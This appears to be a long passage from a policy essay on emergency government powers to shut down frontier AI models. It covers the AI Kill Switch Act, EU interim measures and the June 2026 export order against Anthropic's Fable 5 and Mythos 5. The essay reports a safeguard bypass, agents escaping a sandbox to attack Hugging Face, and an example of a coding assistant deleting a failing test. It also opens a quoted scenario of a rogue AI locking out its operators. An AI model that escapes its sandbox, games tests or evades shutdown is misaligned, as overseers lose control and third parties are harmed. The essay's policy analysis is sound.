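If the power exists because some harms are irreversible, officials must be able to act before anyone gets hurt. The bill partly allows this, because sabotage, concealment and loss of control count as incidents even when they do no damage. But it does not clearly cover a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet. If outside researchers found that a released model would give expert help with a pathogen, the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. The government could argue that a model helping a terrorist is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but that would stretch a clause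 written for systems that escape control.

Read literally, the same clause also covers trivial events. For example, a programming assistant asked to fix a bug will sometimes delete the test that detects it. The assistant is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, so the Secretary could claim the power to issue an order. The proportionality requirement would be the only safeguard against a harsh one.

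Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June export controls and the Hugging Face attack. The June case does not seem to fit, because the bill requires an incident and the Amazon researchers had found only a weakness.

Whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a covered incident is less clear. Such an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI has said that the attack occurred during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out of the sandbox. OpenAI could reply that an evaluation that goes wrong is still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

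It matters less that one of the models was unreleased, because the bill defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power, and OpenAI already sells other systems that meet that test. Roll Call reports that the attacking agent combined an unreleased model with one of OpenAI's existing GPT models. However, the bill would not cover a company testing its first large model before it had any customers.

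Congress could settle the main doubt by adding one sentence that ends the testing exemption as soon as a system leaves its controlled environment. Even then, the Secretary might hear of an attack too late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, far longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

On 26 November 2026 the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in the House Democratic leadership. He has some Republican support beyond his co-sponsor. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky endorsed a kill-switch requirement in October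 but opposed halting AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### Interim measures in the European Union

The European Commission already has a power of this kind. It published draft procedural rules for the AI Act on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final text on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

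Article 5(3), which was kept from the draft, lets the Commission order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model, including keeping the model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also find a *prima facie* infringement, meaning the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act. It must order the measures before it opens the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine.

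Unlike the American bill, Article 5(3) allows officials to act on a risk before it has caused an incident, but only if there is an apparent breach of the law. In theory, a provider that had met all its duties could not receive an order however dangerous its model was, but the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks is so broad that a provider of a dangerous model with weak safeguards would often appear to be in breach.

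Providers have fewer rights against an interim measure than against a fine. A provider facing a fine can see the Commission's file and gets at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The draft offered 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Neither right applies to interim measures, because both begin only once the Commission has sent preliminary findings.

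The provider has to rely on more general protections. Article 94 of the AI Act borrows a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The provider can also ask the EU courts to suspend or annul the decision.

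Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires interim measures to run for a fixed period that the Commission may renew. The Commission could have copied that rule.

The Future of Life Institute strongly supported the power during the consultation. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, calls it indispensable to credible product-safety law. He argues that failures in a general-purpose model can spread quickly because many other companies build products on it and pass its faults on to their users. A regulator that waited for an investigation to end would be trying to remove the fault from thousands of products at once.

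Uuk also asked for two changes that the Commission did not make. The first was to confirm in the text that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The wording probably allows this, since it gives keeping a model off the market only as an example. The second was to let the Commission order interim measures after it has opened proceedings. The present limit seems hard to defend, because a danger may come to light halfway through an investigation. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93, which requires an evaluation before a provider can be made to reduce a risk. The Commission might even delay opening a case to keep its faster power.

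The legal basis may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is too important for procedural rules and belonged in the Act itself. If a court agreed, the EU would lose the power, possibly during an emergency, until its legislature wrote it into law.

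### Amodei's proposal to block models before release

In *Policy on AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent third parties would have to test each model. If they found unacceptable risks, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" (quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). The government could also reverse a release.

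According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposed framework, the scheme would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Testers would look for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control over the system, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

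This fits the argument from irreversible harm better than Lieu's bill does, because the government could act on test results before anyone was harmed. Stopping a model is also least disruptive before release, when no customer depends on it. But this approach depends on the quality of the tests. Evaluators may miss a weakness that outsiders find two months later, which is why the power to reverse a release matters. A power over deployment also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own testing. Anthropic relies on other parts of its plan to prevent such attacks, such as a required security programme covering the whole development environment.

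Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using regulation to lock in its lead, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can afford testing more easily than a rival that has just crossed the threshold. But the thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and the government could use the power against Anthropic's own models.

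### "Radical optionality"

An official who can order a shutdown also needs to know when to do so. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should start building this expertise now. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can yet tell which dangers it will bring. Governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond well.

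Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparation. Developers would report to the government on their models and undergo audits, the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers, and public agencies would test models themselves. Legislatures could also pass rules that take effect only if a defined event occurs. They argue that a 5% chance of making the transition to powerful AI safer would justify the spending on a given measure many times over, even if there were a 95% chance that the money would be wasted.

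Their argument bears on proportionality because they think a better-informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency. Suppose a model starts helping users break into water utilities. Officials who have already tested it may know that disabling one tool would stop the attacks, while officials seeing it for the first time would probably shut down the whole model to be safe. A legislature that creates an emergency power without paying for technical staff should therefore expect harsher orders.

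The essay also gives a reason for caution about writing triggers into law: detailed rules for a new technology go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure, although CISA's yearly updates would help to keep it current. Such flexibility gives officials more control over whom the law covers. Winter and Bullock accept this as a real drawback, and would reduce it by limiting the powers that agencies receive and keeping the agencies answerable to Congress and the White House.

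### Whether a standing power invites use

Officials can use a power that already exists in law more easily than one they have to improvise. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, however, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the kill-switch measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He doubts the government could use it quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and he expects companies to settle for the official minimum instead of competing on safety.

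Supporters reply that in an emergency the government will act with or without a dedicated statute, as it did in June. A statute can at least require officials to identify an incident, choose a proportionate measure, report to Congress and defend the order in court. Anthropic likewise says the blocking power it proposes should come with safeguards against misuse, and that governments could start with a lighter version.

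This is a good reply only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. The AI Kill Switch Act does not change export law or other national-security powers, so an administration that did not want to meet the Act's conditions could use export controls again. Supporters who cite the June order as evidence should want Congress to make the statute the only route to an emergency shutdown, or at least to apply the same conditions to shutdowns under older laws.

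## The case for acting under existing national-security law

Congress has not created a shutdown power for AI, and the state laws on frontier models do not contain one. Defenders of executive action argue that if the government discovers a grave danger in the meantime, it should use existing national-security laws, even though their drafters were not thinking of AI. The Trump administration used such laws in June 2026 to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

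### Why officials want discretion

A regulator following ordinary procedure has to show a company the evidence against it, but the evidence of some threats has to stay secret. Suppose an intelligence agency has intercepted messages in which a foreign military plans to use an American model to break into power stations. Describing the messages in a lawsuit could warn the foreign military that someone is reading them, while a private letter to the developer would not. The need for secrecy is a good argument for acting before a hearing, but a weaker argument against review afterwards, because a judge can read classified evidence in private.

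Delay can also do permanent damage. If a hostile agency has used a model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, it will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that waiting for proof that a model offers adversaries something new "may mean acting too late to matter".

Broad old laws may cover dangers that a purpose-built statute misses. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident, so it probably would not have covered the June case. Export law does not require one.

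The threat of an order may also persuade companies to cooperate voluntarily, which is the reasoning behind Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replied that companies now knew of the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

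### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

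Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials had reason to take the report seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*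 (2026), but he did not explain why he thought so.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and BIS had given it only about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's later lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company switched off both models for everyone that evening. The licence requirement therefore acted as a stop order on those two models, although Anthropic's other models remained available.

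### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and the national cyber director in Washington on 15 June. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that the order took good tools away from people who defend computer networks, while Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind.

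On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to restore access. The signatories included Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act a month later.

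Lutnick partly reopened access on 26 June by letting more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

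On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Before the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity. It also agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

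Anthropic announced more detailed commitments. It would give officials early access to models that advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for government research. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

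Anthropic's promises about future models went well beyond repairing a weakness in Fable 5. Before the order, the government could only invite developers to share models early. While Anthropic's newest public model was offline, the government obtained commitments from the company on releases that nobody had yet found dangerous. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

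### What the two sides dispute

The main dispute is over how serious the weakness was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known.

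Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce that too, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but the security experts who wrote to the government made the same argument. Anthropic also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't settle how serious this weakness was.

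The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Sacks says the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", as quoted in LatestLY's *US Govt's Export Controls on Anthropic Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be true if Amodei declined to withdraw a model over a finding he considered trivial. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on 12 June. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to answer.

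The same person said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch. Officials complained that Anthropic had launched the model without explicit approval and before the government had set up the clearinghouse planned under the June executive order. The order was voluntary, so launching without approval would not have broken any rule.

The Amazon finding does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to get around, and only selected partners could use it. Semafor reports another worry, that a partner Anthropic had given Mythos to, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, had close links to China. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. If the government had secret evidence that mattered, it probably concerned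 these links to China.

Members of Congress also wanted to know who had assessed the danger. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing models. Outsiders would need to see CAISI's work to know whether it had checked Amazon's claim before Lutnick signed the letter.

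### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department requires licences to export goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Normally the department publishes a rule listing what needs a licence. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named export. The letter takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments.

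Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter was unusual because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that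 risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for all foreigners. Such a requirement covers people who pose no obvious risk of passing the model to Russian military intelligence, such as a programmer in Toronto.

Kessler testified that the letter did not need an interagency review. He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an "is informed" letter. This may be true of such letters in general, but the House members had asked about the separate interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler's answer does not explain why Lutnick could skip that process while relying on the same part of the Act.

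### Whether using a model is an export

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, an American chipmaker that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its California office has exported the design to India. The legal question in June was whether a company "releases" its model in this sense when it lets a foreigner type questions into it.

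Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, meaning one that looks tenable before anyone examines it closely. He considered three things that Commerce might claim to control:

- The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, though, so this control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
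- The model's answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software. To justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.

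Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the letter's text and is more doubtful. The letter required a licence for the models themselves. It did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build, so the government would struggle to defend it as a control on outputs.

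The essay also doubts that giving someone access to a model counts as a release. A Fable 5 user sends questions and gets replies, but never sees the weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

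But export law treats a similar risk in ordinary software differently. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code it can run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation more strictly.

Mayer Brown adds that BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this authority now, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

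The Harvard essay has the stronger argument about ordinary users. Rozenshtein's view is close to it, since he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use counts as an export. The order had a better legal basis for restricting foreign employees who handled the weights, but those employees were not the danger that officials described.

Other existing laws may not help either. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, and the Treasury has used it to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and according to the Harvard essay, it is an even weaker basis than export law. People who favour executive action would therefore have a stronger legal basis if the Remote Access Security Act became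 law, but they would then be relying on a new statute.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, a harm the company called "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

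MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that, in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. Decisions made under the 2018 Act are exempt from the statute that usually governs court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

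The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case ended without a decision on whether access to a model is an export, so the government can claim again that it is.

Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because he feared officials could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. In late June, OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reports.

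### Whether the order was proportionate

On the public evidence, a short order limited to Fable 5 might have been proportionate. Lutnick's order was broader than necessary and lasted too long.

The order's aim was legitimate, since any government is entitled to try to keep powerful hacking tools from hostile intelligence services. Whether withdrawing the models served that aim depends on what else those services could use. If Kimi K2.7 gives the same help, the order protected almost nobody. The order was more clearly suited to making Anthropic fix the weakness, because the company had a new classifier ready in under three weeks.

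Necessity is the hardest step for the government. Officials had several milder options:

- They could have set Anthropic a deadline of a few days to repair the weakness. Sacks says they asked for a repair, but the public accounts do not show how long they gave the company.
- They could have limited the order to cybersecurity requests. The company's classifiers already blocked many of these, and its eventual repair was an improved classifier.
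- They could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start, as Lutnick did two weeks later.
- They could have let American organisations that defend critical infrastructure keep Mythos 5 while they investigated any suspicious partner.
- They could have given the order an end date.

Officials could reply that on a Friday evening they had no way of knowing which of these would be enough. Starting with a broad order and narrowing it is safer than widening a narrow one after an attack. This could justify the first few days, but it doesn't explain why network defenders waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, or why the order had no end date.

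The burden on users was large but uneven. Anthropic said that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and most customers could return to an older model. Losses were greater for network defenders and for companies that had rebuilt their products around the model, as Legion said it had. Allied governments complained that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. This burden would have been easy to justify if the bypass had let attackers shut down hospitals or power stations, but it is much harder to justify if the bypass revealed only minor flaws that other models could also find.

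The government also treated Anthropic differently from its rivals. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping those abilities from China and Russia. Some observers suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court later allowed the resulting exclusion, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Mayer Brown suggests a more even-handed method for the future, in which BIS could identify the capabilities that worry it and then publish a temporary control on every model that has them.

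Several facts could change this verdict. If CAISI had found before 12 June that the bypass gave users hacking help that no other public model offered, withdrawing Fable 5 immediately would have been much easier to defend. Intelligence that a hostile service was using Mythos 5 through one of Anthropic's partners would have justified cutting off that partner at once, and perhaps the others until officials had checked them. Records of the talks could show whether Amodei refused a repair that his engineers could have made in hours, or whether officials had already decided on the order when they called him.

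The date Anthropic had a working repair also matters. If the repair was ready only a day or two before 30 June, the government had some reason to keep Fable 5 offline until then. If it had been ready for a week or more, officials were by then keeping the model offline mainly to obtain promises about future models.

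## The case against shutdown powers

Some critics think governments should have no special power to switch off AI models. Most accept that a model can be dangerous, but they argue that officials would often act on weak evidence, and that a shutdown would be more likely to hurt law-abiding users than to stop attackers.

### Mistaken shutdowns

A mistaken stop order harms everyone who relies on the model. According to CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so shutting down a model in effect shuts down those services too. If many of them use the same model, they all lose it at once. An abrupt stop can also leave a task half done, such as a payment that has left one account but not reached the other.

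Shutting down a model may hurt network defenders more than attackers. R Street, the think tank where Adam Thierer works, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the June order against Anthropic. She said the people who found the weakness had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask, and she called the government's response an "own goal". The same technique reportedly worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online. An attacker can switch to any other model that works, while a hospital's security team can usually use only the tools its employer has approved.

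False alarms add to the cost. Suppose officials receive 50 credible warnings over several years, and one of them concerns a real attack that would do $20 billion in damage. If they suspend a model for a week after each warning, and each suspension costs $200 million, the total cost is $10 billion. If a suspension has a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the expected saving is also $10 billion, and the policy breaks even. Once hospitals and banks depend on the models, each suspension costs more and the policy does net harm.

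Supporters of the power reply that an order need not cover the whole model. Officials could block one capability, exempt defenders or have the company move essential services to an earlier version. A hospital needs a fallback anyway, because hosted services sometimes fail even without a government order. This reply is good where the developer can separate the dangerous use from the rest, but weaker where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, as in June.

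### The switch as a target

A required shutdown mechanism gives attackers a new target. A CyberScoop commentary compares it to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. The commentary reports that researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorized parties exploit this back door.

The Clipper chip is better evidence that a mandated mechanism may fail at its purpose than that criminals will take it over. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the data field on which the government's access depended. They could then keep the encryption and shut the government out.

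CyberScoop's commentary acknowledges another limit of the comparison, which is that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. An attacker who controlled the switch could not read anyone's data but could cut off every customer at once. The attacker might steal an administrator's password, bribe an employee or forge a government order. Forgery is a realistic danger, since in 2021 hackers posing as police obtained customer data from Apple and Meta with fake emergency requests.

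However, any company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off. Anthropic did so within hours in June, without a kill-switch law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out the order itself, so officials would not need remote access. Companies could confirm each order through a separate channel and require two employees to approve a shutdown. With these precautions, the added risk seems small for hosted models, though it would grow if the government required every developer to use the same mechanism.

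The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its servers to lock out its operators. A software switch might well fail in that case, and someone would have to cut the power or the network connection. The title's stronger claim, that a switch would cause a disaster, assumes that essential services depend heavily on a few models and have no substitute. That may become true, but when Anthropic withdrew two models in June, the reported result was lost work and business.

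### Models beyond the switch's reach

R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number and visit the place where it is installed, but anyone can reach an online model with an email address and a tool that disguises their location. Nothing in the June order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

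Ordering a developer to switch a model off for everyone works only if the developer still controls every copy. Once the model's weights have been published or stolen, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it, and further training can remove its safeguards. A government could make a website delete the files, but it could not recover the copies that people already had.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, treats the security of open-weight models as a federal policy priority. The useful time to act on these models is before their release.

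This argument limits the value of a shutdown power but does not make it useless. The security experts who protested against the June order said that downloadable Chinese models were only months behind. During those months, software makers could repair flaws that only the newest hosted models can find. The power would also cover a developer's own experiments. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have stopped them if it had noticed in time. The case for a shutdown power gets weaker as open models catch up, and Anthropic's tests with Kimi K2.7 suggest that they have already caught up on some hacking tasks.

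### Fewer reports of incidents

Officials learn about most incidents from developers, who may disclose less if a report could get their main product shut down. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's server. Its developer thinks that reporting the break-in would bring a 5% chance of a stop order costing $400 million, an expected cost of $20 million. It thinks that staying silent would bring a 20% chance of being found out and fined $1 million, an expected cost of only $200,000, so it has a strong reason to hide the break-in.

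Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, accepts part of this reasoning, although he has not rejected shutdown powers. As head of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, he wants an exchange with companies that is "candid and comprehensive" and does not hold back development, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is also building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). A jailbreak led to the June order, so developers may hesitate to report another.

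The calculation changes if officials treat hidden incidents more harshly. Suppose they issue a stop order in half the cases where they discover a concealed break-in. A developer that stays silent then has a 10% chance of losing $400 million, an expected cost of $40 million, and does better to report. A shutdown power can therefore encourage disclosure if developers expect hidden incidents to be discovered and trust officials to go easier on those who come forward.

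Governments can offer only limited leniency to AI developers that report their own violations. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA. A government could promise AI developers the same protection from fines, but it couldn't sensibly promise to leave a dangerous model running because the developer had reported it. It could promise to let the developer try to repair the fault first, and then to use the mildest measure that would work.

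There is little evidence yet on how much a shutdown power would discourage developers from reporting incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it later acknowledged, even though no federal statute on AI shutdowns existed at the time. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may have been enough to keep it quiet. A legal duty to report, with protection for employees who reveal a concealed incident, would probably affect disclosure more than whether a shutdown power exists.

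### Favouritism and foreign customers

A power over individual products lets officials reward friends and punish critics. R Street argues that the June order created a tool that this or any later administration could use against any "inconvenient" company without having to show actual harm. Supporters answer that a statute could require officials to publish their criteria and apply them to every model with the same capability.

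CyberScoop asks why foreign governments would run American agents that Washington could order shut down, and predicts that a kill-switch law would speed up Europe's efforts to build its own technology. But the June order has already given those governments reason to worry. A statute with narrow grounds for shutdown and court review might reassure them more than a promise not to legislate, as long as it also limited the government's older powers.

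### Opposition to the power and to its design

Some critics of shutdown orders don't want to abolish the power to issue them. Anthropic objected to the June order, but Dario Amodei proposes that government be able to block dangerous models. The security experts who wrote to the government asked it to lift one set of controls, but they could still want better ones.

R Street objects both to the design of the June order and to the power itself. It criticizes the order's missing criteria, lack of notice and reliance on a third party's claim, all of which a careful statute could address. It objects to the power itself because it fears that any such order becomes a permanent political tool.

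CyberScoop's commentary goes further and opposes any required switch, whether in chips or in models. It also argues that revenue and computing cost are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, that CISA would have too much discretion, and that the testing exemption would exclude incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, although this last point is open to dispute. Correcting these faults would improve the bill but wouldn't win over critics who object to the switch itself.

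Congress could answer the security objection by creating a power to order shutdowns without requiring developers to build a new mechanism. But a developer that could not disable a single feature would then have to switch off everything. The mechanism that CyberScoop's commentary condemns could therefore allow milder orders.

However it is drafted, a shutdown power cannot fix the problem of copied weights. To address it, governments need rules that apply before a developer releases or loses a model, whether or not they adopt such a power.

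### Liability and audits

The main alternative to a shutdown power is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that its agents will do $100 million in damage, and a better sandbox would cut this to 2%. The sandbox would reduce expected damages by $8 million, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would buy it for up to that amount. Officials would not have to predict which model is dangerous, because the developer, which knows the most about its model, would pay for misjudging the risk.

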